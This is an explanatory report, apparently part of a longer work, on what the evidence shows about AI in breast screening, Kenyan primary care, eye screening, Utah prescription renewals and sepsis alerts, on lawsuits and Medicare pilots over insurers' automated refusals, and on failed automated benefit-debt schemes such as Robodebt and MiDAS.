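In medicine, researchers have randomly assigned real patients to care with or without AI and then followed them, whereas the experiments on AI judges used case files prepared for research. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the strongest results come from tasks such as breast screening. AI advice to clinicians in general practice has led to better notes and fewer apparent errors, but nobody has yet shown that it makes patients healthier. The few systems that act without a doctor do narrow tasks.

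### Breast screening in Sweden

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers at four Swedish sites randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening supported by an AI system called Transpara. The system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, but it never cleared a woman on its own. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

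The table's figures come from two analyses of the trial, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). False alarms are recalls minus cancers found.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
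| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers, raised only seven more false alarms and did 44% fewer readings.

Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are an important test because they include tumours that the radiologists missed. Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance that AI support would be acceptable if it raised the rate of interval cancers by less than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore ruled out an increase of 20% or more but did not establish a reduction. The journal's announcement, reprinted by ecancer as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and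 advanced breast cancers* (2026), wrongly presents the 12% reduction as a proven benefit.

The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit to patients. The AI group had 420 cancers and the other group 355, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours. Some of the difference may be chance, and some is probably cancers that double reading would have found at a later screening. But some may be cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding those raises the percentage without helping anyone. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive and mostly small. The other 23 were in situ (they had not spread into surrounding tissue), and about half of those were of the more dangerous high-grade type. Later screening rounds should show how much the women gained from earlier detection.

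The trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Results from routine use elsewhere are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. A German study of 463,094 women found a detection rate of 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so differences other than the use of AI may have contributed to these results.

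Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, compared AI and radiologists on the same scans. The AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. But radiologists read every scan in that study, so no woman depended on the AI alone. Gommers told ecancer that the larger trial does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist read every examination.

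### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year under supervision. Penda's AI Consult tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the patient's record as the officer fills it in. A green mark means the tool found no concerns, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer can ignore. A red alert stays on the screen until the officer acknowledges it, but the officer still makes all the decisions.

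In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians at each clinic to use the tool. For the rest, the tool ran in the background and logged alerts that nobody saw. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

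The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. Judging by the published figures, treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. The panel evidently used a strict standard, and two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

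The tool had little effect until Penda persuaded its staff to use it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which was not statistically significant, and clinicians with the tool left red alerts unresolved about as often as colleagues who could not see them. Penda then made the software faster, appointed staff at each clinic to coach their colleagues, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the group without the tool. Clinicians with the tool also spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 for those without it.

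The study provided little evidence about patients' health. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care, since those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so than those who received only appropriate ones.

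### The randomised trial at Penda

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool's effect on health in a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. A treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

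Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). The groups were spread unevenly across clinics, however, and after the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is easy to misread because the unadjusted failure rate was higher with AI.

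The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures. Few patients in primary care get seriously worse whatever the clinician does, so smaller benefits are hard to detect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

The officers' notes did improve. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to approve the diagnosis and treatment plan when the officer had used AI. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better writing rather than better care. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in how well officers prescribed antibiotics or managed high blood pressure.

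The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72%. Experiments have shown that wrong AI advice can mislead doctors, but at Penda officers more often failed to act on good advice. Unlike the earlier study, the trial gave officers no extra encouragement to act on the AI's advice.

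None of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, appeared to result from the tool. If reviewers would have recognised every case of harm caused by the tool, finding none among 4,693 patients puts the rate of such harm below about 0.06%, by the rule of three. That is reassuring for an advisory tool, but Penda treats more than 1,000 patients a day, so a rate just under that limit could still mean one harmed patient every two days. The AI model cost about four cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower, but this comparison leaves out the cost of building and supporting the software.

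### Chatbots that patients use themselves

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. The chatbot questioned patients before they saw a specialist, who received a summary with a suggested diagnosis and tests. Patients were randomly assigned to use it alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. Consultations lasted 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone and 4.4 minutes for those who had not used it. Patients who used the chatbot found it easier to communicate with their doctor, and help from staff made no measurable difference.

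Specialists rated the summaries far more useful than the usual referral information, but the reports for comparison patients contained only age and sex. A nurse's written summary would have been a harder test. Tao and colleagues also looked for signs that specialists were copying the chatbot's conclusions and found no systematic difference in their notes. The researchers measured time and experience but did not establish whether patients got better.

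Chatbots have been less useful to people using them without a clinician. In a randomised experiment led by the University of Oxford, members of the public used AI to decide what to do about invented medical cases. They did no better than people who used other methods, such as an internet search, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). Unlike the Chinese specialists, who could correct a poor summary by asking another question, people at home had nobody to correct a misunderstanding.

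### Eye screening without a specialist

In 2018 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

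The developer tested the system on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. Among the 819 whose results the researchers could analyse, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of them and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 people and sent 65 to a specialist unnecessarily. About 4% of the people it cleared had more than mild disease.

Many people with diabetes never have a specialist examine their eyes, which makes a 4% miss rate among cleared patients less worrying. In a 2024 trial by Wolf and colleagues, 164 young people with diabetes received either an AI eye examination during a regular appointment or a referral to a specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the examination, compared with 22% of those who received a referral. As with abandoned small claims, much of the benefit comes from reaching people who would otherwise get nothing.

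### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further by letting an AI system renew prescriptions, a task state law normally reserves for licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) can waive such laws for a limited test, and it signed a 12-month agreement with the company Doctronic. Patients request renewals online from Doctronic's chatbot.

The scheme covers about 190 common drugs for patients with chronic conditions who are already on stable treatment. It excludes drugs for attention-deficit disorders, injections, and medicines that need regular laboratory tests. The chatbot must pass a case to a physician if it detects a possible drug interaction or the patient reports worrying symptoms, according to Medical Economics (2026). Doctronic says its malpractice insurance covers the AI's decisions.

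JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* explains that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the AI can approve later ones in that class on its own. Staff then check samples. Even if physicians found no errors in those 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2%. In Utah's similar scheme with Legion Health, a psychiatric care company, the AI passes the first stage only if physicians agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions, and the second only if they agree with more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. An AI with four disagreements in the first 250 would pass, but its true disagreement rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. The second stage provides much better evidence because it covers more decisions, but by then the AI's decisions take effect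 before a physician reviews them.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had not been consulted about the Doctronic scheme, called for its immediate suspension. The board's main medical objection was that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Even if physicians usually agreed with the chatbot, that would not answer the objection if they saw only the information it had collected. A doctor with the full record, or with the patient in the room, might notice that the drug is no longer the best choice. In its May *Policy Memorandum*, the state's AI office considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records, and compared the information used in the scheme with what doctors usually have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair if doctors often renew without much checking. Medical Economics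 quotes the argument for speed, that people who cannot get a timely renewal may skip doses.

At launch, Doctronic reported that its AI's treatment plans had matched doctors' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. Those cases were not prescription renewals, so the figure is weak evidence for this scheme. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every order in July and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The scheme's first six months therefore tested the AI's advice but could not show how safely it renews prescriptions without a doctor's review. Perrone also reported that the scheme's five-member oversight board was made up of AI specialists, none of them doctors.

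### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model shows why hospitals cannot rely on a supplier's own tests. In 2021, Wong and colleagues examined its alerts for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how well the model separated patients with sepsis from those without it, on a common scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one alerted patient in eight had sepsis.

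Epic released a revised version in 2022 that no longer used antibiotic orders as an input and that hospitals could train on their own patients. In 2024 the FDA authorised a different sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, after reviewing evidence of its accuracy. Since January 2025, federal rules have required suppliers of certified record systems to tell hospitals how they built and tested their predictive models. The U.S. health department proposed dropping this requirement at the end of that year. The failure of Epic's original version is therefore weak evidence about current tools, but a hospital still has to test each one on its own patients.

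### Clearance, updates and liability

The FDA authorises a device for a stated purpose, so a company cannot simply extend an eye-screening system to other diseases. But under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors does not count as a device. The main conditions are that it does not analyse medical images or signals, and that the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance to let such software offer one recommendation instead of several options in some situations. These rules encourage suppliers to leave the final decision with a doctor, whether or not the doctor has time to review the basis for the advice.

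Two of the language-model tools described above reached patients without being reviewed as medical devices. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. Utah waived its own requirements for the other tool, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

A trial tests only one version of a product, so its results may not apply after an update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of Transpara, which the Swedish trial used, with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Under the Swedish rules, the share of these cancers whose mammograms only one radiologist would read would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%.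 A worse update could raise that share even if the radiologists' instructions stayed the same.

Since December 2022, U.S. law has let the FDA approve a plan for future updates along with the device. The developer specifies which changes it may make and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. The plans suit a mammography tool with a fixed task better than a tool like AI Consult, whose underlying model comes from another company and can do many things that nobody listed in advance.

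Malpractice law gives hospitals another reason to keep a doctor involved. American courts generally ask whether a doctor gave the care that a reasonable doctor would have given, so following bad advice from a machine is not in itself a defence. Ignoring good advice can also be risky. In two of the deaths in Penda's 2025 study, AI Consult had generated red alerts, but one clinician had no access to them and the other may not have seen them. A log of such alerts could help a bereaved family show in a lawsuit what the clinic might have known.

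The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' mistakes and insure against them. The maker of IDx-DR has agreed to do so. A clinic using it therefore knows whom to hold responsible, which is less clear when a doctor approves a language model's advice. But an insured system is not necessarily safe, and a patient would still have to discover the error and show that it caused harm.

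### What other institutions could copy

A benefits agency could easily copy Penda's method by giving a tool to a random half of its caseworkers and running it for the rest without showing them its output. Penda's experience also suggests that the agency should plan for staff who ignore the tool, since it changed little until managers got clinicians to respond to it.

Sweden's saving is harder to reproduce because two people were already doing the work, and AI removed the need for most of the second readings. An agency with one caseworker per claim has no second reading to remove, although it could use risk scores to decide which refusals need a second caseworker. It would also lack an equivalent of interval cancers, which reveal many missed tumours within two years, because claimants who are wrongly refused and give up leave no sign of the error.

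Medical screening also differs from benefit decisions in what follows a positive result. A woman recalled by radiologists has more tests before any treatment, and a patient referred by IDx-DR sees an eye specialist, but a benefit refusal takes effect unless the claimant challenges it. An agency could follow the safer medical pattern by letting AI approve straightforward claims and sending every possible refusal to a person, but it would then need audits to find mistaken payments.

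Patients and radiologists also want the same answer, but in a lawsuit, or when an insurer refuses to pay for treatment, one side gains from the other's loss, so accuracy alone would not be enough. An institution that judged its decisions only by how well they were documented could draw the wrong conclusion about an AI tool. At Penda, the notes clearly improved, but the trial could not establish any benefit to patients.

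## What happens when AI helps to refuse payment for care?

Before a patient receives a treatment, American health insurers often decide whether to pay for it, a practice called prior authorisation. The doctor sends a request with medical records, and the insurer checks them against its coverage rules. In claim review, the insurer does a similar check after the treatment, when the bill arrives.

Unlike a radiologist reading a scan, an insurer keeps the money when it refuses a request, and the sums can be large. Traditional Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, paid an average of $16,000 per stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*, by the health policy research organisation KFF. A refusal can also be right, since unnecessary procedures cost other people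 money and can injure the patient. Outsiders therefore need to know how many refusals are wrong, which neither lawsuits nor appeals have shown so far.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Many older Americans get their Medicare cover from private insurers through a scheme called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, one of those insurers, used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued the company in 2023. They allege that the tool overrode doctors' decisions, Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The families say this broke UnitedHealth's insurance agreements.

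STAT, a health news outlet, had earlier reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the number of days the software projected, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If managers enforced that goal, the software in effect set the length of stay, no matter who signed the decision.

UnitedHealth denies this. A company spokesperson said the tool only helps inform families and providers about the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, according to Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

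As of August 2026, the court had made only procedural rulings and had not decided whether the allegation was true. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, some only in part. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for a class action. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, opposed UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence against the plaintiffs' claim that members had overpaid for their insurance.

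The documents could help settle the factual dispute. If approved stays usually ended on the predicted day even when the patient's doctor had recommended a longer stay, the company's description of the tool as a guide would be hard to believe.

### Cigna's bulk review of claims

The lawsuit against Cigna, another large insurer, concerns a program called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). The plaintiffs allege that Cigna used it to reject hundreds of thousands of claims automatically, although California law required someone to examine each one. Hilton reported in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* that Cigna called the suit baseless and said that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx.

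In March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue. He dismissed the claims for denial of benefits because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025). InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that he also agreed with Cigna that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment.

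That ruling points to a practical difficulty for patients. A refusal letter may not show whether software played any part in the decision, so a patient may have to sue before knowing whether they have grounds to.

The case was still at the evidence-gathering stage in August 2026. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August removed one plaintiff and left two. According to a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, and the parties were coordinating witness interviews with a similar class action in Connecticut. Neither these filings nor the 2025 ruling contains a court finding that Cigna's use of PxDx was unlawful.

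### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare rarely required advance approval for care until January 2026, when it began testing the requirement in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The test, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, is due to run until the end of 2031. Private companies review the requests, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, encourages them to use AI.

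The services include steroid injections for back pain, knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency chose services with a history of fraud, waste or inappropriate use, and left out emergency care. A doctor can skip the request, but a company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Medicare's coverage rules have not changed.

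The companies earn money only from refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* starts from the average cost of the service in the region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. Several rules are meant to discourage wrong refusals:

- A licensed clinician must review every refusal.
- Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense.
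- A company can earn only one payment per patient for a given service, and loses it if a resubmission or appeal succeeds.
- CMS audits decisions and can cut a company's pay or remove it from the programme.

These rules make a wrong refusal unprofitable if the doctor challenges it, but the company still earns money if nobody does and no audit catches it. A company with a low quality score loses only 5% to 10% of its payment, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for its records.

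The right to appeal also protects patients less than it appears to, because they can only appeal a denied claim, and there is no claim until they have had the treatment. Someone who can't risk the bill has to rely on the doctor to resubmit the request.

### WISeR's first months

Many of the early failures were administrative. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some after 23 days, despite a three-day limit. Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that Arizona's contractor had sent no decision letters. Both contractors said they had since fixed most of the problems, and Arizona's blamed a compressed timetable. These failures came from a rushed launch rather than an AI model, but they still left patients with no decision to challenge.

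Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished, and said it would approve every request until the system was ready. Automatic approval is usually the safer default for patients when software fails. Doctors in Ohio still complained in March of waiting weeks for answers. The *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Senator Cantwell's office says hospitals in Washington reported that approvals took four to eight weeks for procedures that had previously taken about two.

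Refusals were common in some states. EFF found that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, had refused more requests than it approved. In Texas, reviewers approved about 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, so more than half of the requests refused at first were later approved. The figures do not show whether these first refusals were wrong or the doctors had left out documents.

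University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* describes the first study of WISeR's effects, by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett. They compared the six states with the rest of the country from two years before the launch to six months after it. Use of steroid injections fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and use of other targeted services fell by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, so an unrelated trend is unlikely to explain the drop.

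The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, perhaps because doctors learned what the reviewers wanted. The drop in the other services shrank from 21% to 18%. Neprash said the study could not determine whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. It also could not isolate the effect of AI, because no state introduced the same requirement with human reviewers alone.

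WISeR's future depends partly on Congress. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the notice creating WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress first. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against considering a repeal. The temporary spending law that left the programme running expires on 11 December 2026, so lawmakers could try to stop WISeR in the next spending law.

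### What appeals reveal about refusals

Medicare Advantage has a longer record. The 2024 figures in the table come from a KFF analysis summarised in the American Hospital Association's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*. The 2025 figures, which insurers had to publish by March 2026, come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026).

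| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | 7.7% | 12% of standard requests, 10% of urgent ones |
| Refusals appealed | 11.5% | Not published |
| Appealed refusals overturned | 80.7% | 67% (standard requests only) |

The two years are not directly comparable. The 2025 figures cover only the largest insurers, and KFF weighted them by number of members. Insurers that handle fewer requests per member tend to refuse a larger share of them, so this weighting can produce a higher average even if nothing has changed.

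As with England's disability benefit appeals, the overturn rate is not an error rate, because some appeals succeed when the doctor supplies a document that was missing from the original request. Appeal rules also affect the rate. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to reverse refusals earlier. In Medicaid managed care, where private plans run public insurance for people on low incomes, upheld refusals do not automatically go to an outside medical reviewer, and insurers overturned 47% of appealed refusals. Among the largest Medicare Advantage insurers, the rate ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to more than 90% at Centene. Centene may have made worse initial decisions or been more willing to correct them.

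Suppose that an insurer refuses 10,000 requests, patients appeal against 1,000, and 800 of those appeals succeed. Assume that every overturned refusal was wrong and every upheld one was right. If a fraction q of the 9,000 unappealed refusals were also wrong, the overall error rate among refusals is

(800 + 9,000q) / 10,000 = 0.08 + 0.9q.

Based on the appeals alone, q could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. The insurer could narrow this range by having independent clinicians check a random sample of the unappealed refusals. The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals, assuming the clinicians find that a fifth of the sampled refusals were wrong.

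| Evidence about the 9,000 unappealed refusals | Wrong refusals among all 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 800 to 9,800 |
| 60 errors in a random sample of 300 | About 2,200 to 3,000 |
| 240 errors in a random sample of 1,200 | About 2,400 to 2,800 |

The first 300 checks provide most of the information, and at half an hour each they would take one clinician about a month. For each case, the reviewers should decide whether the refusal was right given the papers the insurer had, and whether it would have been right given the patient's full record. If the refusal was wrong given the insurer's papers, the insurer or its software made the error. By checking the full record, reviewers can also find patients who lost care because of missing paperwork.

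The same method could help answer Neprash's question about WISeR. CMS could sample refused requests that doctors never resubmitted and publish the share that met Medicare's criteria.

### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Some legislators have responded by requiring that people, not AI, make the decision to refuse care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, though insurers may use AI in the process. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making such refusals, even in part. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage also require a physician or another appropriate professional to review a refusal on medical grounds.

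Evidence that these laws changed outcomes is lacking. Published figures cannot provide it because insurers do not have to report which decisions involved AI. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approved or refused using AI. If it passed, researchers could compare refusals and overturn rates before and after a state's law took effect, using a state without such a law as the control.

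A clinician's signature may not be enough. WISeR required a clinician's review from the start, and Virtix still refused more requests than it approved. Those refusals may have been correct, but the requirement evidently did not keep them rare. A clinician can also sign after reading only the software's summary, and experiments on rubber-stamping show why that is risky. A stronger law would require the insurer to record what the clinician read and how often clinicians disagreed with the software.

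### The case for instant approvals

Insurers' best argument for automation is that it could speed up approvals. Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026), in *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, worry about inappropriate denials but accept that faster reviews could get patients treated sooner. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers fully approved about 49 million requests. Software could have approved many of them immediately without refusing anybody, and a mistaken approval would usually have cost the insurer money rather than deprived a patient of care.

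Reviews are already fairly quick. KFF found a median response time of about a day for standard requests in 2025, when the legal limit for Medicare Advantage was 14 days. It thinks AI and electronic systems probably explain part of this speed. But 24% of insured adults told KFF in July 2025 that their insurer had delayed their care in the past two years. A group of insurers promised in June 2025 to expand real-time approvals by 2027, but some later declined to sign an update to the pledge (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026, *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process*).

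Automating approvals leaves the difficult cases to clinicians, who may assume a request is weak because the software did not approve it. An insurer could test for this by adding some unmarked requests that the software would have approved to the clinicians' queue and counting how many the clinicians refuse.

An insurer that approves nearly every request for a service may not need to require prior authorisation for it. Massachusetts examined insurers' data and then banned prior authorisation for many services from doctors in an insurer's network, including physical therapy and radiology for cancer patients. Some of these services had high approval rates and were among the most requested.

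## What happened when governments automated decisions about benefits and debts?

Three governments used software to claim back benefits from large numbers of people, and later had to refund or compensate many of them. Two of the systems, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, used arithmetic and fixed rules. The Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases, but officials chose the repayment rule that ruined families, and judges upheld that rule.

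In all three cases the agency had already paid the benefit and most people had spent the money, so a wrong decision put them in debt. The Australian figures in the table come from a 2021 Federal Court judgment. The others come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017); the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a progress report on compensation; and the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the government's written answers to members of parliament.

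| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Spread yearly income evenly over the year | Compared records and issued fraud findings | Scored applications to decide which ones staff checked |
| People affected | About 433,000 faced unlawful debts | 49,910 faced fraud allegations, many of them wrong | 43,753 recognised victims |
| How long it lasted | 2015 to November 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 | The recovery rule lasted about ten years, until October 2019 |
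| Money | About A$751 million wrongly collected | $20.8 million in refunds | €6.9 billion spent on redress by the end of 2025 |

### Robodebt's averaging error

Robodebt looked for people who had received too much in benefits since the 2010–11 financial year. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only yearly income, so the software divided the year's income evenly across the fortnights. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, told ANU Reporter that the "debts" came from the difference between this average and the income people had reported while on benefits.

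Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the work and claims a benefit for the other half. For simplicity, assume the benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$550 |
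| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | A$100 |

Although she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing, the software would calculate that the agency had overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,850.

Averaging income is accurate only for people who earn about the same all year. The Conversation cites official 2014 data showing that nearly 40% of Australian casual workers did not work the same hours each week, and about 53% had pay that varied from one pay period to the next. According to Austaxpolicy, governments had amended social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage benefit recipients to take such work. The scheme was therefore most likely to produce false debts for people who had taken the casual work that earlier governments promoted.

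Before Robodebt, a mismatch between tax and benefit records gave staff a reason to investigate, and they could ask the employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the department asked recipients to explain the mismatch. If they did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be five years old, the department based their debt on the averaged figure. This shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients. The department could take the money from wages or bank accounts, and it paid private debt collectors a percentage of what they recovered, according to a summary of the official inquiry by the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia.

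People who appealed often won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions had rejected income averaging. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department did not appeal them to a higher level, where a ruling would have been public. Each successful appeal therefore cancelled one person's debt, while the department kept using the same method for everyone else.

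The Robodebt scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued it for almost three more years, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In 2023 the royal commission called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The government has refunded the money it collected, paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2021 settlement, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

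None of this required AI, since a clerk with a calculator would have created the same false debts, only more slowly. A more advanced model would not have solved the problem either, because a yearly total doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

### How MiDAS turned mismatched records into fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handled unemployment benefits, and its designers intended it to run without human oversight, according to Bridge Michigan. It compared people's claims with the wages their employers reported each quarter. A woman might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose her job and claim benefits for the remaining eight. Her wages average $500 a week over the full 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden earnings in every week of her claim.

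MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. Fraud requires intent, and neither wage records nor a failure to reply proves it. Robodebt had accused people only of owing money. Under MiDAS, they could have to repay the supposed overpayment plus a penalty of four times that amount.

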